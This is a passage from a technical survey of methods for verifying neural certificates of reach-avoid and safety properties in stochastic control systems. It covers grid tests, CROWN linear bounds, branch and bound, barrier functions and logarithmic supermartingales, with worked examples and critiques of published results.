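A failed grid test at a state y means only that the verifier's upper bound on the expected next value was not below V(y) − τK. Ansaripour and colleagues call this a violation. They call it a hard violation if y also fails the inequality without the margin,

E[V(f(y, π(y), ω))] < V(y).

Dropping the margin means setting τ = 0. A finer grid reduces τ but does not change the inequality without the margin, so only retraining can remove a hard violation.

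In the running example, the candidate V(x) = |x − 0.4| has a hard violation at x = 0.4, where it is zero but its expected next value is 0.2. Now take V(x) = |x| again, with two noise cells, a mesh size of 0.02 and K = 5. The test requires a fall of more than 0.1. At x = 0.22 the verifier can guarantee a fall of only 0.06, so the test fails. But because this fall is positive, a finer grid will be enough.

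The finer grid is needed only near the target. Forty cells of width 0.04, each tested at its centre, cover the region outside the target, and only the three nearest the target on each side fail. Halving these six cells gives twelve new centres, which all pass with a mesh size of 0.01. The smallest margin is at 0.21, where the verifier guarantees a fall of 0.055 and the test requires more than 0.05. The whole check takes 52 tests, compared with 80 for a grid that is fine everywhere.

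Ansaripour and colleagues implemented this kind of local refinement. If a check finds violations but no hard ones, the verifier retests the failing cells with a mesh size of 0.5τ. They also use a global schedule that halves τ every second round from the fifth round on, as long as the verifier finds no hard violation. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a recursive version that keeps splitting failing cells and returns a counterexample as soon as a cell fails even with τ = 0. The reach-avoid experiments split each cell at most once. Halving a cell along every axis produces 2^n smaller cells for n state variables, so local refinement, too, takes more computation as the dimension grows.

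In practice, the verifier cannot always tell the two kinds of failure apart, because a hard violation is defined by the true expectation and the verifier has only an upper bound on it. With a single noise cell, for instance, V(x) = |x| fails at the edge of the target even with τ = 0. The loop would then retrain a valid certificate when it only needed more noise cells. A sample mean would often reveal the mistake, and using one would be safe because sorting the failures affects what the loop does next but not what it accepts as a proof.

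When an initial or safety check fails, it is easier to tell a real violation from a loose bound, because the verifier can evaluate V exactly at any single state. If V exceeds 1 at an initial state, the learner has to retrain. If only the IBP bound for the cell exceeds 1, smaller cells may be enough.

### What success proves and what a timeout leaves open

If every check passes, then from every initial state the policy has probability at least p of reaching the target without entering the unsafe set, with no time limit. But the loop is not guaranteed to produce a candidate that passes. The loss is not convex in the network weights, so gradient descent can settle on a poor candidate even when the network could represent a valid certificate. Chatterjee and colleagues also point out that the learner is not monotone, meaning that another round of training can make V worse. Fixing V at the states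 that failed can cause failures at states that passed before.

A timeout is therefore not evidence that the policy is bad, and neither is a hard violation. The candidate |x − 0.4| has a hard violation, yet the policy in the running example reaches the target with probability one. A hard violation rules out only that certificate for that policy, and another certificate may work. Showing that a policy misses its threshold requires an upper bound on its probability of success, which this loop does not compute.

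### The reach-avoid experiments

In their AAAI 2023 paper, Žikelić and colleagues ran tests on versions of Lechner and colleagues' linear system and pendulum, and on a task in which an agent must reach a target while avoiding two obstacles. The policy and certificate networks each had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, and each run had a three-hour limit. For every system they tried several thresholds p and reported the highest one that the verifier confirmed.

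No existing method gave reach-avoid guarantees over unlimited time for such systems, so the baseline was adapted from Lechner and colleagues' method. It trains an RSM without regard to safety, rescales it to satisfy the initial condition, and calculates a probability from its lowest value in the unsafe set. The policies in this comparison were pretrained for 100 iterations. A second experiment started with weaker policies, pretrained for only 20. The loop first attempted verification with these policies unchanged, then trained them further along with the certificate.

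| System | Baseline RSM | RASM | Weak policy, fixed | Weak policy, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 83.4% | 93.3% | failed (10 rounds) | 96.7% (4 rounds) |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | failed (7 rounds) | failed (7 rounds) |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% | failed (9 rounds) | 80.9% (3 rounds) |

Nothing in the baseline's training made its RSM large in the unsafe set. For the pendulum, the baseline's probability of 47.9% means that its RSM was only about 1.9 times as high in the unsafe set as its limit on the initial set, while the RASM was about 12.7 times as high.

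The second experiment shows why it helps to train the policy inside the loop. The loop failed on all three systems with fixed policies and succeeded on two with trainable ones. Žikelić and colleagues describe this as repairing unsafe policies, but failing to find a certificate within three hours does not establish that the original policies were unsafe. They may have met the specification in a way that was too hard to certify, and further training may have made them easier to verify as well as safer. The pendulum result shows that the loop depends on a reasonable starting policy.

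Small differences between the columns mean little. For the linear system, the probability was higher when training started from the weaker policy (96.7%) than from the stronger one (93.3%), which suggests that the choice of thresholds and the randomness of training can shift the result by a few percentage points. The percentages are also lower bounds, so a policy with a higher percentage is not necessarily safer.

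### Staying in the target

The proof for a RASM covers the system only until it enters the target, which is not enough if the task is to keep a pendulum balanced. Lechner and colleagues assume that the system cannot leave the target again, but noise can easily break this assumption. If it does, an RSM is still valid, but the system may leave and return forever.

The expected decrease cannot also hold everywhere inside the target if the state space is closed and bounded. A continuous V then has a minimum, and at that point the expected next value can't be lower. An older certificate from the analysis of probabilistic programs requires only that V not rise in expectation inside the target. Ansaripour and colleagues note that their verifier could not check this, since its grid test always requires a strict decrease.

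Their stabilizing ranking supermartingale requires a decrease in only part of the target. Let Δ be the longest distance that the system can move in one step. For some positive ε, M and δ, the certificate must satisfy:

- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- The expected value falls by at least ε at every state where V(x) ≥ M.
- V(x) ≥ M + L_V · Δ + δ at every state outside the target.

The states with V(x) ≤ M form a core inside the target. By the argument for RSMs, the system reaches this core with probability one from anywhere. A single step out of the core can raise V to at most M + L_V · Δ. To leave the target, the system then has to climb by at least another δ before it falls back into the core, although V tends downwards. By the maximal inequality, this happens with probability at most

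q = (M + L_V · Δ)/(M + L_V · Δ + δ),

which is less than 1. After each such excursion the system returns to the core with probability one, so the probability of N or more excursions is at most q^N. This tends to zero as N grows. With probability one, the system therefore leaves the target only finitely often and then stays. Summing q^N over N also bounds the expected number of excursions by q/(1 − q), or (M + L_V · Δ)/δ.

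The third condition limits how small the target can be. V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, so every state in the core must be more than Δ away from every state outside the target. In the running example, the longest step is 0.6, from 1 to 0.4, so a symmetric target must extend beyond |x| = 0.6, even though the state never leaves |x| ≤ 0.2 once it enters that range. The target must be this large because the condition uses the longest step anywhere in the state space, although steps near the target are much shorter.

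The verifier sets M = 1 without loss of generality, because V can be rescaled. It uses the grid test for the expected decrease and IBP for the bound outside the target. The paper mistakenly describes testing the cells where the lower bound on V is below M, which would skip cells where V is above M throughout. The correctness proof requires testing every cell that contains a state with V ≥ M, so the verifier should select cells where an upper bound on V is at least M. The printed loss for the third condition also adds L_V and Δ instead of multiplying them, but this can affect only training.

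Ansaripour and colleagues presented their results at the ATVA conference in 2023. They modified the linear system and the pendulum so that noise could push the state out of the target, and kept the policy fixed for the first three rounds because this made training more stable. The verifier confirmed both systems:

| System | Rounds | Mesh size | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | 0.0007 | 3,660 |
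| Pendulum | 4 | 0.003 | 2,619 |

Each grid has about four million cells for only two state variables. The targets covered about 97% of the state space for the linear system and 98% for the pendulum, whose target left out only two thin strips at the largest angles. Staying in that target is a much weaker property than staying upright. The certificates imply smaller regions where the systems eventually remain, which the paper plots, but the specification did not require them. For the pendulum, the paper gives q = 0.97, so the bound allows an expected 32 excursions before the system settles.

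An ablation compared two margins in the training loss, a fixed value of 0.1 and the margin the verifier uses, τK. Switching from 0.1 to τK cut the pendulum's runtime from 7,004 to 2,619 seconds and its rounds from eight to four. For the linear system, it raised the runtime from 3,660 to 4,405 seconds and the rounds from five to seven. The main results use the faster setting for each system, and Lechner and colleagues made the same choice.

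### Value functions as candidates

The loop trains its certificate from scratch, although proximal policy optimisation has already trained another function of the state, an estimate of the value function. The value function is the expected sum of future rewards under the policy, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ < 1. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proved that with a suitable reward the exact value function can be turned into a certificate.

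The idea is simplest for a system that has to keep visiting a target. Give a reward of 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere. The value is then at most 1/(1 − γ), so

W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − value(x)

is nonnegative. Each step outside the target brings the next reward one step closer and removes one factor of γ from it. The value therefore rises in expectation, and W falls. If the expected time to reach the target is at most H from every state outside it, W falls by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step.

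Abate and colleagues extend this to any property that linear temporal logic can express, such as visiting two regions again and again while avoiding a third. One of their reward designs requires knowing which sets the system can never leave under the policy. The other requires only the specification, but it discounts future rewards only at states with a nonzero reward. Both theorems hold for continuous state spaces. They do not replace verification, because they assume that the policy satisfies the property with probability one and that suitable expected waiting times are bounded. They also do not cover probability thresholds below one, which RASMs handle. In practice, a user would estimate the value function, convert it into W and check the certificate conditions directly, as for any other candidate.

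The paper does not carry out such a check over a continuous space. Abate and colleagues work through their continuous example by hand, using the same dynamics as the running example, x' = 0.5x + w, but starting from x = 100. Their experiments use a maze of 20 by 20 cells in which each move has only a few possible outcomes, so they could compute value functions exactly by solving linear equations and test the conditions at every reachable state. For each of eight specifications, the certificate passed for a policy that satisfies the specification with probability one and failed for a policy that does not. They leave neural value functions and continuous state spaces to future work.

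Switching to the grid verifier would raise at least two problems. First, if the system cannot leave the target, W jumps from 0 inside the target to at least 1 everywhere outside. The theorems allow this jump, but the grid test needs a finite Lipschitz constant, so a network would have to replace the jump with a slope, preferably inside the target, where an RSM does not need to decrease. Second, the guaranteed decrease can be very small. With γ = 0.99 and H = 7, the theorem guarantees only about 0.009 per step for a function that can reach 100, so a small error in the learned value function could hide the decrease.

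## Linear bounds instead of Lipschitz constants: neural barrier functions

The grid verifier tests individual states and uses one Lipschitz constant, K, for the whole state space to cover the states between them. In 2022, Mathiesen and colleagues instead divided the state space into boxes and bounded the certificate over each box between two linear functions, whose slopes can differ from box to box. They used this method to check stochastic barrier functions, which bound the probability of becoming unsafe within H steps by γ + βH. Their systems have the form x' = F(x) + w, where F is the dynamics with the policy inserted and w is the noise. One can use the same bounds to check the expected decrease of an RSM by replacing β with −ε.

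### Two lines around a ReLU

The linear functions come from CROWN, a method for proving that small changes to an image cannot change a classifier's answer. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, start from a single unit. Suppose the input z of relu(z) lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the unit simply returns z, and if u ≤ 0, it returns 0, so in both cases a single line describes it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the unit has its kink inside the interval, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

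a · z ≤ relu(z) ≤ u · (z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line may have any slope a between 0 and 1. CROWN uses a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU.

For a whole network, CROWN works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, it replaces each unit with a positive weight by its upper line and each unit with a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a linear function of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the step until the bound depends only on the network's input. It needs l and u for every unit, so it first runs the same procedure for each hidden layer in turn. For m layers of n units, the running time grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues report bounds for networks with over 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor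 core.

For |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x) on [−0.1, 0.3], IBP gave an upper bound of 0.4. The linear upper bounds on the two terms are 0.75x + 0.075 and −0.25x + 0.075. Their sum, 0.5x + 0.15, is at most 0.3 on this interval, which is the true maximum of |x|. This bound is tighter because the slopes partly cancel before we maximise the sum, whereas IBP maximises each unit separately and then adds the results.

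CROWN's lower bound is worse than IBP's here. CROWN's rule gives x for the first unit and 0 for the second, so it proves only |x| ≥ x, which allows values down to −0.1, while IBP gives a lower bound of 0. This happens because the rule minimises an area instead of maximising the bound's lowest value. A verifier can compute both bounds and keep the better one.

### Integrating the bound exactly

To bound the certificate B at the next state, we treat F and the addition of the noise as extra layers in front of B. The enlarged network has two inputs, x and w. Fix a box q of states and divide the noise space into cells r_1, …, r_k. For every x in q and w in r_j, CROWN then gives an inequality of the form

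B(F(x) + w) ≤ a_j · x + c_j · w + d_j.

Multiply both sides by the density of the noise and integrate over r_j. The state x is constant in this integral and w appears only linearly, so the right-hand side becomes

P_j · (a_j · x + d_j) + c_j · m_j.

P_j is the probability that the noise falls in r_j, and m_j is its partial mean, the integral of w times its density over r_j. This step loses nothing, because the integral of a linear function depends on the distribution only through these two quantities. For uniform noise, and for Gaussian noise with independent coordinates, both have closed forms. Adding up the cells gives

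E[B(F(x) + w)] ≤ Σ_j [P_j · (a_j · x + d_j) + c_j · m_j].

CROWN also gives a lower bound on the current value, B(x) ≥ a · x + b on q. Subtracting it yields

E[B(F(x) + w)] − B(x) ≤ (Σ_j P_j · a_j − a) · x + Σ_j (P_j · d_j + c_j · m_j) − b.

The right-hand side is linear in x, so finding its maximum over q is a linear program. If q is a box, the maximum is at the corner given by the signs of the coefficients. The largest of these maxima over all boxes is a valid β, or zero if they are all negative. This is Theorem 3 of Mathiesen and colleagues. The printed statement takes the maximum over boxes that lie inside the safe set, but the boxes have to cover it. This matters in their linear benchmark, where the safe set is a disc, because no finite set of boxes inside a disc can cover it.

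The grid verifier multiplies each noise cell's probability by the worst value of V in that cell. Theorem 3 instead uses the mean of the noise, rather than its worst value, wherever the composed function is linear. It also compares B(x) with its expected next value at the same x, whereas the Lipschitz proof allows for the case where one falls while the other rises.

### The running example

Both differences appear in the running example. With V(x) = |x|, one state box [0.2, 1] and one noise cell [−0.1, 0.1], the next state 0.5x + w lies between 0 and 0.6. Neither ReLU unit has its kink inside its interval, so CROWN's lines are exact, giving V(x') = 0.5x + w and V(x) = x. The noise cell has probability 1 and partial mean 0, so the bound on the expected change is 0.5x − x = −0.5x, which has its maximum of −0.1 at x = 0.2. This one box and one noise cell therefore prove the full decrease of 0.1,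 and the same argument applies to the mirror-image box [−1, −0.2]. The grid needed about 80 states with two noise cells each, and no grid was fine enough with a single noise cell.

Dividing the space into boxes is not enough for this. With interval bounds, V(x') could be as high as 0.6 and V(x) as low as 0.2, so the same pair of cells would allow a rise of 0.4. Interval bounds also don't capture how the action depends on the state. On this box, x + u + w ranges over [−0.4, 1] if x and u vary independently, although u is always −0.5x. A linear bound combines the x terms first, so x + u becomes 0.5x.

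The advantage shrinks where a cell contains a kink. An RSM doesn't have to be checked around zero, because those states belong to the target, but a barrier function does, and |x| grows most there. The table gives Theorem 3's bound on the growth for different cells. The cells to the left of zero mirror those to the right.

| State boxes near zero | Noise cells | Bound on the growth of \|x\| |
|---|---|---|
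| [−0.2, 0.2] | 1 | 0.2 |
| [0, 0.2] | 1 | 0.133 |
| [0, 0.2] | 2 | 0.075 |
| [0, 0.05] and [0.05, 0.2] | 2 | 0.06 |
| exact value | | 0.05 |

In the first row, both bounds are constant, with |x'| at most 0.2 and |x| at least 0. With the barrier |x|/0.9 and initial states up to 0.3, the failure bound would reach 1 after three steps instead of twelve. Splitting at the kink makes the lower bound on |x| exact, and splitting the noise at zero makes the upper bound on |x'| exact for half of the next states. This small example has one kink in an obvious place, but a trained certificate with hundreds of units has hundreds of kinks, and most boxes contain many of them until the partition is fine.

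Nonlinear dynamics cause a second loss, because CROWN has to enclose F between linear functions too. For a smooth function whose second derivative is at most M in absolute value, the line through the ends of an interval of width h is off by at most Mh²/8, so halving the interval cuts this bound to a quarter. For the sine of a heading angle and an interval of width 0.2, the bound is 0.005. Halving the mesh size only halves the Lipschitz margin τK. At a ReLU kink the error of the linear bound also only halves, but this error occurs only in the cells that contain the kink. The method extends to non-additive noise, but CROWN must then relax F in the noise as well.

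### Branch and bound

Because the error varies so much between boxes, Mathiesen and colleagues use branch and bound, a search that starts with a few large boxes and refines only those that could still affect the answer. They run it separately for each barrier condition. For the condition that B be at least 1 on the unsafe set, the verifier looks for the minimum of B there and repeats three steps:

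- It splits every remaining box in half along one axis. It chooses the axis with the largest product of box width and slope, where the slope is the sum of the absolute slopes of the two linear bounds.
- It computes new linear bounds on each half.
- It discards boxes that no longer overlap the unsafe set, and boxes whose lower bound exceeds the smallest upper bound found so far, since the minimum cannot lie in them.

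The search stops when the lower bound is at least 1 in every remaining box, which proves the condition. It also stops when the overall lower and upper bounds on the minimum differ by less than a chosen tolerance, because further splitting would gain little. The searches for γ and β work the same way with maxima, but they have no threshold to reach, so they stop only when the bounds are within the tolerance. In the running example, a verifier could drop the boxes beyond |x| = 0.2 after one pass, because those boxes can only contribute −0.1 and β cannot be negative, and spend the rest of the search on the states around zero.

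Each split produces two boxes, whereas halving a grid cell along every axis produces 2^n. Splitting one axis at a time reduces the number of boxes most when B varies mainly along a few axes. If every axis matters equally, n rounds of splitting produce the same 2^n boxes. The upper bounds also help to classify failures. If the upper bound on B is below 1 at an unsafe state, the violation is hard, meaning that further splitting cannot remove it.

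The discarding rule in the printed pseudocode can lead the verifier to accept an invalid barrier, because it uses the smallest upper bound over whole boxes, including parts outside the unsafe set. Suppose one box straddles the boundary and B is 0.5 on its safe half and 2 on its unsafe half, while a second box lies wholly in the unsafe set and B is 0.9 there. The second box violates the condition, but the search discards it because its lower bound exceeds 0.5. The next split removes the safe half of the first box, and the verifier then accepts the barrier. The rule is sound if the smallest upper bound comes only from unsafe states.

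### Training and the 2022 results

Mathiesen and colleagues also use linear bounds in training. The learner samples states and surrounds each with a small box of half-width ϵ. It penalises the worst value B could take in the box and estimates the expectation from 500 noise samples. The loss combines the violations of the conditions with the failure bound γ + βH. Training begins with all the weight on the failure bound and gradually shifts it to the violations. Larger boxes produce a flatter barrier, which has a smaller β but a larger γ, because B must still reach 1 on the unsafe set.

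The certificates had three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, compared with one or two such layers in the grid experiments. The baseline was sum-of-squares optimisation, then the standard way to find barriers for stochastic systems. It searches for a polynomial barrier and proves each condition by writing an expression as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. The table gives the certified lower bounds on the safety probability over a horizon of ten steps, and a dash means the optimisation found no barrier.

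| Barrier | Linear, 2 variables | Polynomial, 2 variables | Dubins car, 3 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree 4 | 0.690906 | 0 | – |
| Polynomial, degree 8 | 0.975079 | 0.232710 | – |
| Polynomial, degree 13 | 0.998405 | 0.681383 | – |
| Polynomial, degree 15 | 0.999761 | – | – |
| Neural | 0.999969 | 0.991664 | 0.870272 |

On the linear system, the neural barrier gives a failure bound about eight times smaller than the best polynomial does, but the neural barrier took a few hours to train and verify, while the polynomial took minutes. On the polynomial system, the neural bound is about 38 times smaller. In the contour plots, the region where the barrier is below 1 is much smaller for the degree-8 polynomial, which cannot follow the shape of the two separate obstacles as closely. This probably explains the difference, because neither kind of barrier can prove anything for an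 initial state where its value is 1 or more.

The Dubins car is a simple vehicle model with a position and a heading. Its sine and cosine terms rule out a direct polynomial encoding, so the baseline had to use linear bounds on the dynamics. With the printed parameters, the benchmark is also easier than it looks, because the car cannot reach a position limit in ten steps. It starts 0.95 from the nearest limit and moves 0.1 per step, at first parallel to that limit. The true probability of hitting a position limit is therefore zero, but the certified bound is 0.13. None of the three systems contains a neural controller, although the method allows one inside F.

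### Does leaving the domain count as safe?

Linear relaxations may not exist on the unbounded cells that Gaussian noise requires. Mathiesen and colleagues solve this by setting B to zero outside the bounded domain X. Noise values that take the system outside X then add nothing to the expectation, so the verifier only has to partition a bounded set of noise values.

This choice is inconsistent with their definition of safety. They freeze the system when it leaves X and define the safety probability as the probability that it stays in the safe set, a subset of X, so leaving X counts as a failure. But the proof of the bound γ + βH bounds only the probability that B reaches 1, and a path that leaves X ends where B is zero. The bound therefore covers only the probability of entering the unsafe part of X, not of leaving X.

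As an extreme case, suppose that all of X is safe and the system jumps out of X at the first step. The function B = 0 then satisfies all the barrier conditions with γ = β = 0, so the theorem certifies a safety probability of 1, although the probability is 0 by the definition.

In the polynomial benchmark the obstacles lie inside X, so a path can leave X without touching them. In the Dubins benchmark a path can leave the safe set within ten steps only by exceeding the heading limit of π/2. The heading turns by about 0.105 per step, and if the printed 0.01 is the variance of its noise, the heading has a probability of about 5 percent of being beyond the limit at the tenth step. The true safety probability is then 1 if leaving X does not count as a violation, and at most about 0.95 if it does. The certified 0.870 is below both values, so it may well be correct, but the argument given for it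 proves only the weaker property, which allows paths to leave X.

Setting B to 1 outside X would repair the argument. Noise values that lead outside X would then contribute their full probability to the expectation, so β would have to account for the probability of leaving in a single step. If a user only cares about the obstacles and the system can do no harm outside X, the original choice is valid, but the specification should state this assumption.

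### When the dynamics are a neural network

Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, avoid the problem by treating every state outside the safe set as unsafe. They also swap the roles of the two functions, so the closed loop is a trained network f plus Gaussian noise and the barrier is a degree-4 polynomial. They enclose f in linear bounds, and the barrier needs no relaxation.

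Because B is a polynomial, the method can compute its expectation exactly without dividing the noise into cells. If y = f(x) is the next state before the noise w is added, E[B(y + w)] is a polynomial in y whose coefficients depend on the moments of w. For example, if B(y) = y² and w has mean zero and variance σ², the expectation is y² + σ². Since y is the output of a network, the method lets it take any value between linear lower and upper bounds on f(x) in each box of states, and requires E[B(y + w)] ≤ B(x) + β for all of these values. This is a polynomial inequality, so sum-of-squares optimisation can find the barrier and prove that it satisfies the inequality at the same time.

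The experiments compare these linear bounds with a version that takes less computation and uses only the smallest and largest values of f in each box. The table shows the finest partition for six of the networks.

| System | State variables | Layers × units | Boxes | Safety, intervals | Safety, linear bounds | Minutes, linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 480 | 0.854 | 0.995 | 0.43 |
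| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | 0.448 | 0.492 | 6.3 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2 × 128 | 3,840 | 0.101 | 0.331 | 225 |
| Husky robot | 4 | 2 × 256 | 4,800 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 401 |
| Husky robot | 5 | 1 × 512 | 1,728 | 0 | 0 | 171 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 1 × 512 | 288 | 0 | 0.088 | 26 |

Linear bounds gave higher probabilities for similar computing time, except for the five-variable robot, where neither version proved anything. Adding layers hurts the results more than widening them, because relaxation errors build up from layer to layer. The probabilities are also weaker than they look, because the printed values of β fit the safety formula only for a horizon of one step. With β above 0.3, as in most of the harder cases, the formula would give no guarantee over four steps. Where the certified probability was below 0.95, Mazouz and colleagues added a correcting control in the boxes with too much growth.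 A linear program chose this control to push the next state towards the barrier's minimum. With this correction, all but a few runs with linear bounds reached 0.95.

Both 2022 methods already divide the state space into boxes, so the barrier can be defined directly on those boxes. In *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) let B take a single constant value in each box. Its expected next value is the sum of these constants, weighted by the probabilities of moving to each box, and linear programming finds the best constants without training. They report that these barriers outperform both polynomial and neural ones and scale to eight state variables. This is a serious challenge to neural barriers from some of the researchers who introduced them. A software toolbox, *StochasticBarrier.jl* (2026), supports polynomial and piecewise-constant barriers and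 handles non-polynomial dynamics through piecewise linear bounds.

### Bounds on gradients, without noise

Researchers have since applied linear bounds to certificates in continuous time. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) verifies control barrier functions, which prove that some admissible control can always keep the system in a safe region. The condition concerns how fast the barrier function B changes as the system moves, so it contains the network's gradient multiplied by the dynamics, whereas CROWN bounds only the network's value.

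The gradient of a network is a product of one matrix per layer, and the new method builds linear bounds on this product layer by layer. It handles products with McCormick relaxation. If s is at least s₀ and t is at least t₀, then (s − s₀)(t − t₀) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

s · t ≥ s₀ · t + t₀ · s − s₀ · t₀,

which is linear in s and t. The same device combines the gradient with linear bounds on the dynamics. The verifier divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and splits undecided ones along their longest edge. It also checks the opposite bounds, which can prove that a candidate is invalid.

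On two benchmarks with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units, the method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for the solver dReal. It also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. The hardest benchmark took 36 minutes and required more than three million simplices, although no system had more than four state variables. These systems are deterministic, so the condition contains no expectation and the method has no equivalent of the noise cells in Theorem 3. Adding noise in continuous time would introduce second derivatives of the network, so the bounds would have to cover one more order of derivative.

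## Logarithmic certificates for success probabilities near one

Mathiesen and colleagues use linear bounds that adapt to each box of states. Badings and colleagues (CAV 2025) return to the grid test, which uses a single Lipschitz constant for the whole state space, and make that constant smaller. They train the certificate network to represent the logarithm of a reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM), which can be much flatter than the RASM itself, and they compute tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the policy and the certificate. With both changes, they verify success probabilities of up to 0.999999, compared with the 0.967 maximum reported by Žikelić and colleagues.

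### How steep a RASM has to be

For a threshold p, a RASM has to rise from at most 1 on the initial set to at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set. If dist is the smallest 1-norm distance between an initial state and an unsafe state, its Lipschitz constant satisfies

L_V ≥ (1/(1 − p) − 1)/dist.

At a distance of 0.5, the right-hand side is 18 for p = 0.9 and about 20,000 for p = 0.9999. No training method or better algorithm for computing Lipschitz constants can avoid this increase.

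A steep certificate needs a fine mesh around the initial states, because its expected decrease there cannot grow in proportion to its steepness. The grid test requires V to fall in expectation by more than τK, where τ is the mesh size and K is at least L_V. At an initial state outside the target, V is at most 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the test can pass only if τK is less than 1. With L_V at 20,000, the mesh size around such states must be below 0.00005. A uniform grid that fine over a square of side 2 would have 1.6 billion states, each with its own set of noise cells.

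### The logarithmic conditions

A logarithmic RASM (logRASM) is a continuous function V, possibly negative, with three properties:

- V(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
- V(x) ≥ log(1/(1 − p)) at every unsafe state.
- For some ε > 0, log E[exp(V(f(x, π(x), ω)))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) < log(1/(1 − p)).

Here log is the natural logarithm. V now has to rise only from 0 to log(1/(1 − p)), so the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant becomes

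L_V ≥ log(1/(1 − p))/dist.

For p = 0.9999 and a distance of 0.5, this bound is 18.4, about the same as an ordinary RASM's bound for p = 0.9. Cutting the permitted failure probability by another factor of ten adds 4.6 to this bound but multiplies the ordinary RASM's bound by about ten.

To see that a logRASM proves the specification, let W = exp(V). The first two properties make W at most 1 on the initial set and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set. The third gives

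E[W(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ e^(−ε) · W(x),

so W falls in expectation by at least a fixed fraction of its value. The definition of a RASM requires a fixed amount instead. On a closed and bounded state space V has a minimum v, so W is never below e^v and falls by at least e^v · (1 − e^(−ε)). W is therefore a RASM, and the original theorem applies to it.

The converse also holds for any strictly positive RASM W. If W falls by at least ε, then

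log E[W(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ log(W(x) − ε) ≤ log W(x) − ε/W(x).

Since W(x) is below 1/(1 − p) wherever the third property applies, log W falls by at least ε(1 − p) in the logarithmic sense. Logarithmic certificates can therefore prove the same specifications as positive RASMs, but they are easier for a network to represent, and a verifier can check them on a coarser grid.

### The grid test in logarithmic form

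Badings and colleagues surround each grid state y with a box-shaped cell. Let m(y) be an IBP lower bound on V over the whole cell. The verifier tests

log E[exp(V(f(y, π(y), ω)))] < m(y) − τK₀, where K₀ = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1).

K₀ lacks the extra L_V in the original K because m(y) already accounts for states in the cell with a lower current value than y. The verifier applies the test at every grid state y for which m(y) is below log(1/(1 − p)) and the cell contains a state outside the target.

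To prove that the test is enough, take any state x in the cell of y and apply the same noise value to both. By the argument for the original grid test, V at the next state from x exceeds V at the next state from y by at most τK₀. Taking exponentials turns this difference into a factor of e^(τK₀). The factor does not depend on the noise, so it can move outside the expectation:

E[exp(V(f(x, π(x), ω)))] ≤ e^(τK₀) · E[exp(V(f(y, π(y), ω)))].

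If y passed the test, the expectation on the right is below exp(m(y) − τK₀). The two factors cancel, which leaves

E[exp(V(f(x, π(x), ω)))] < exp(m(y)) ≤ exp(V(x)).

Because the grid is finite, a single margin ε > 0 holds at all its states. The expected next value of exp(V) is therefore at most e^(−ε) times its current value wherever the definition requires a decrease.

The verifier bounds the expectation with noise cells, as before, but takes the exponential of the IBP upper bound on V in each cell.

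### What Jensen's inequality costs

Jensen's inequality implies that log E[exp(Z)] ≥ E[Z] for any random quantity Z. A function V that satisfies the logarithmic decrease condition therefore also falls by at least ε in ordinary expectation. The converse can fail, so the logarithmic condition is stricter for a given V. Badings and colleagues state the inequality correctly but conclude that their condition is "easier to satisfy". This must be a slip, because they begin the next sentence with "Nevertheless" and explain that the smaller threshold has the larger effect in practice.

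The cost arises because the exponential gives more weight to noise values that raise V. When V(x') varies little with the noise, the difference between the two sides is about half its variance. In the running example, consider

V(x) = a(|x| − 0.3), with a = log(1,000,000)/0.6 ≈ 23.

V is 0 at the edge of the initial set, where |x| = 0.3, and about 13.8 at the edge of the unsafe set, where |x| = 0.9, which is the level required for p = 0.999999. At the edge of the target, where |x| = 0.2, the mean of V falls by 2.30, but the logarithm of the mean exponential falls by only 1.54. This gap, which is due to Jensen's inequality, is a third of the decrease in the mean.

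A logRASM needs a slope of only 23, while an ordinary RASM for the same probability threshold needs a slope of at least 999,999/0.6, or about 1.7 million. An ordinary RASM also can't fall by more than 1 from its value at an initial state, but a logRASM can fall to any negative value. The logRASM's smaller threshold therefore outweighs its stricter decrease condition.

### Why the logarithmic test allows a coarser grid

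One could also train V as a logRASM but check exp(V) with the ordinary method. Values of a RASM above 1/(1 − p) do not matter, so we can cap exp(V) at that level. Its slope is then at most L_V/(1 − p), and the ordinary method gives the test

E[exp(V(f(y, π(y), ω)))] < exp(m(y)) − τK′, where K′ = K₀/(1 − p).

The logarithmic test has exp(m(y) − τK₀) on the right-hand side instead. This is always larger, and therefore easier to satisfy. Since e^(−t) ≥ 1 − t for every t,

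exp(m(y) − τK₀) ≥ exp(m(y)) − exp(m(y)) · τK₀,

and exp(m(y)) is below 1/(1 − p) wherever the verifier applies the test. The ordinary method uses the steepest slope that exp(V) has anywhere, while the logarithmic test uses a slope that shrinks with the value of exp(V) itself.

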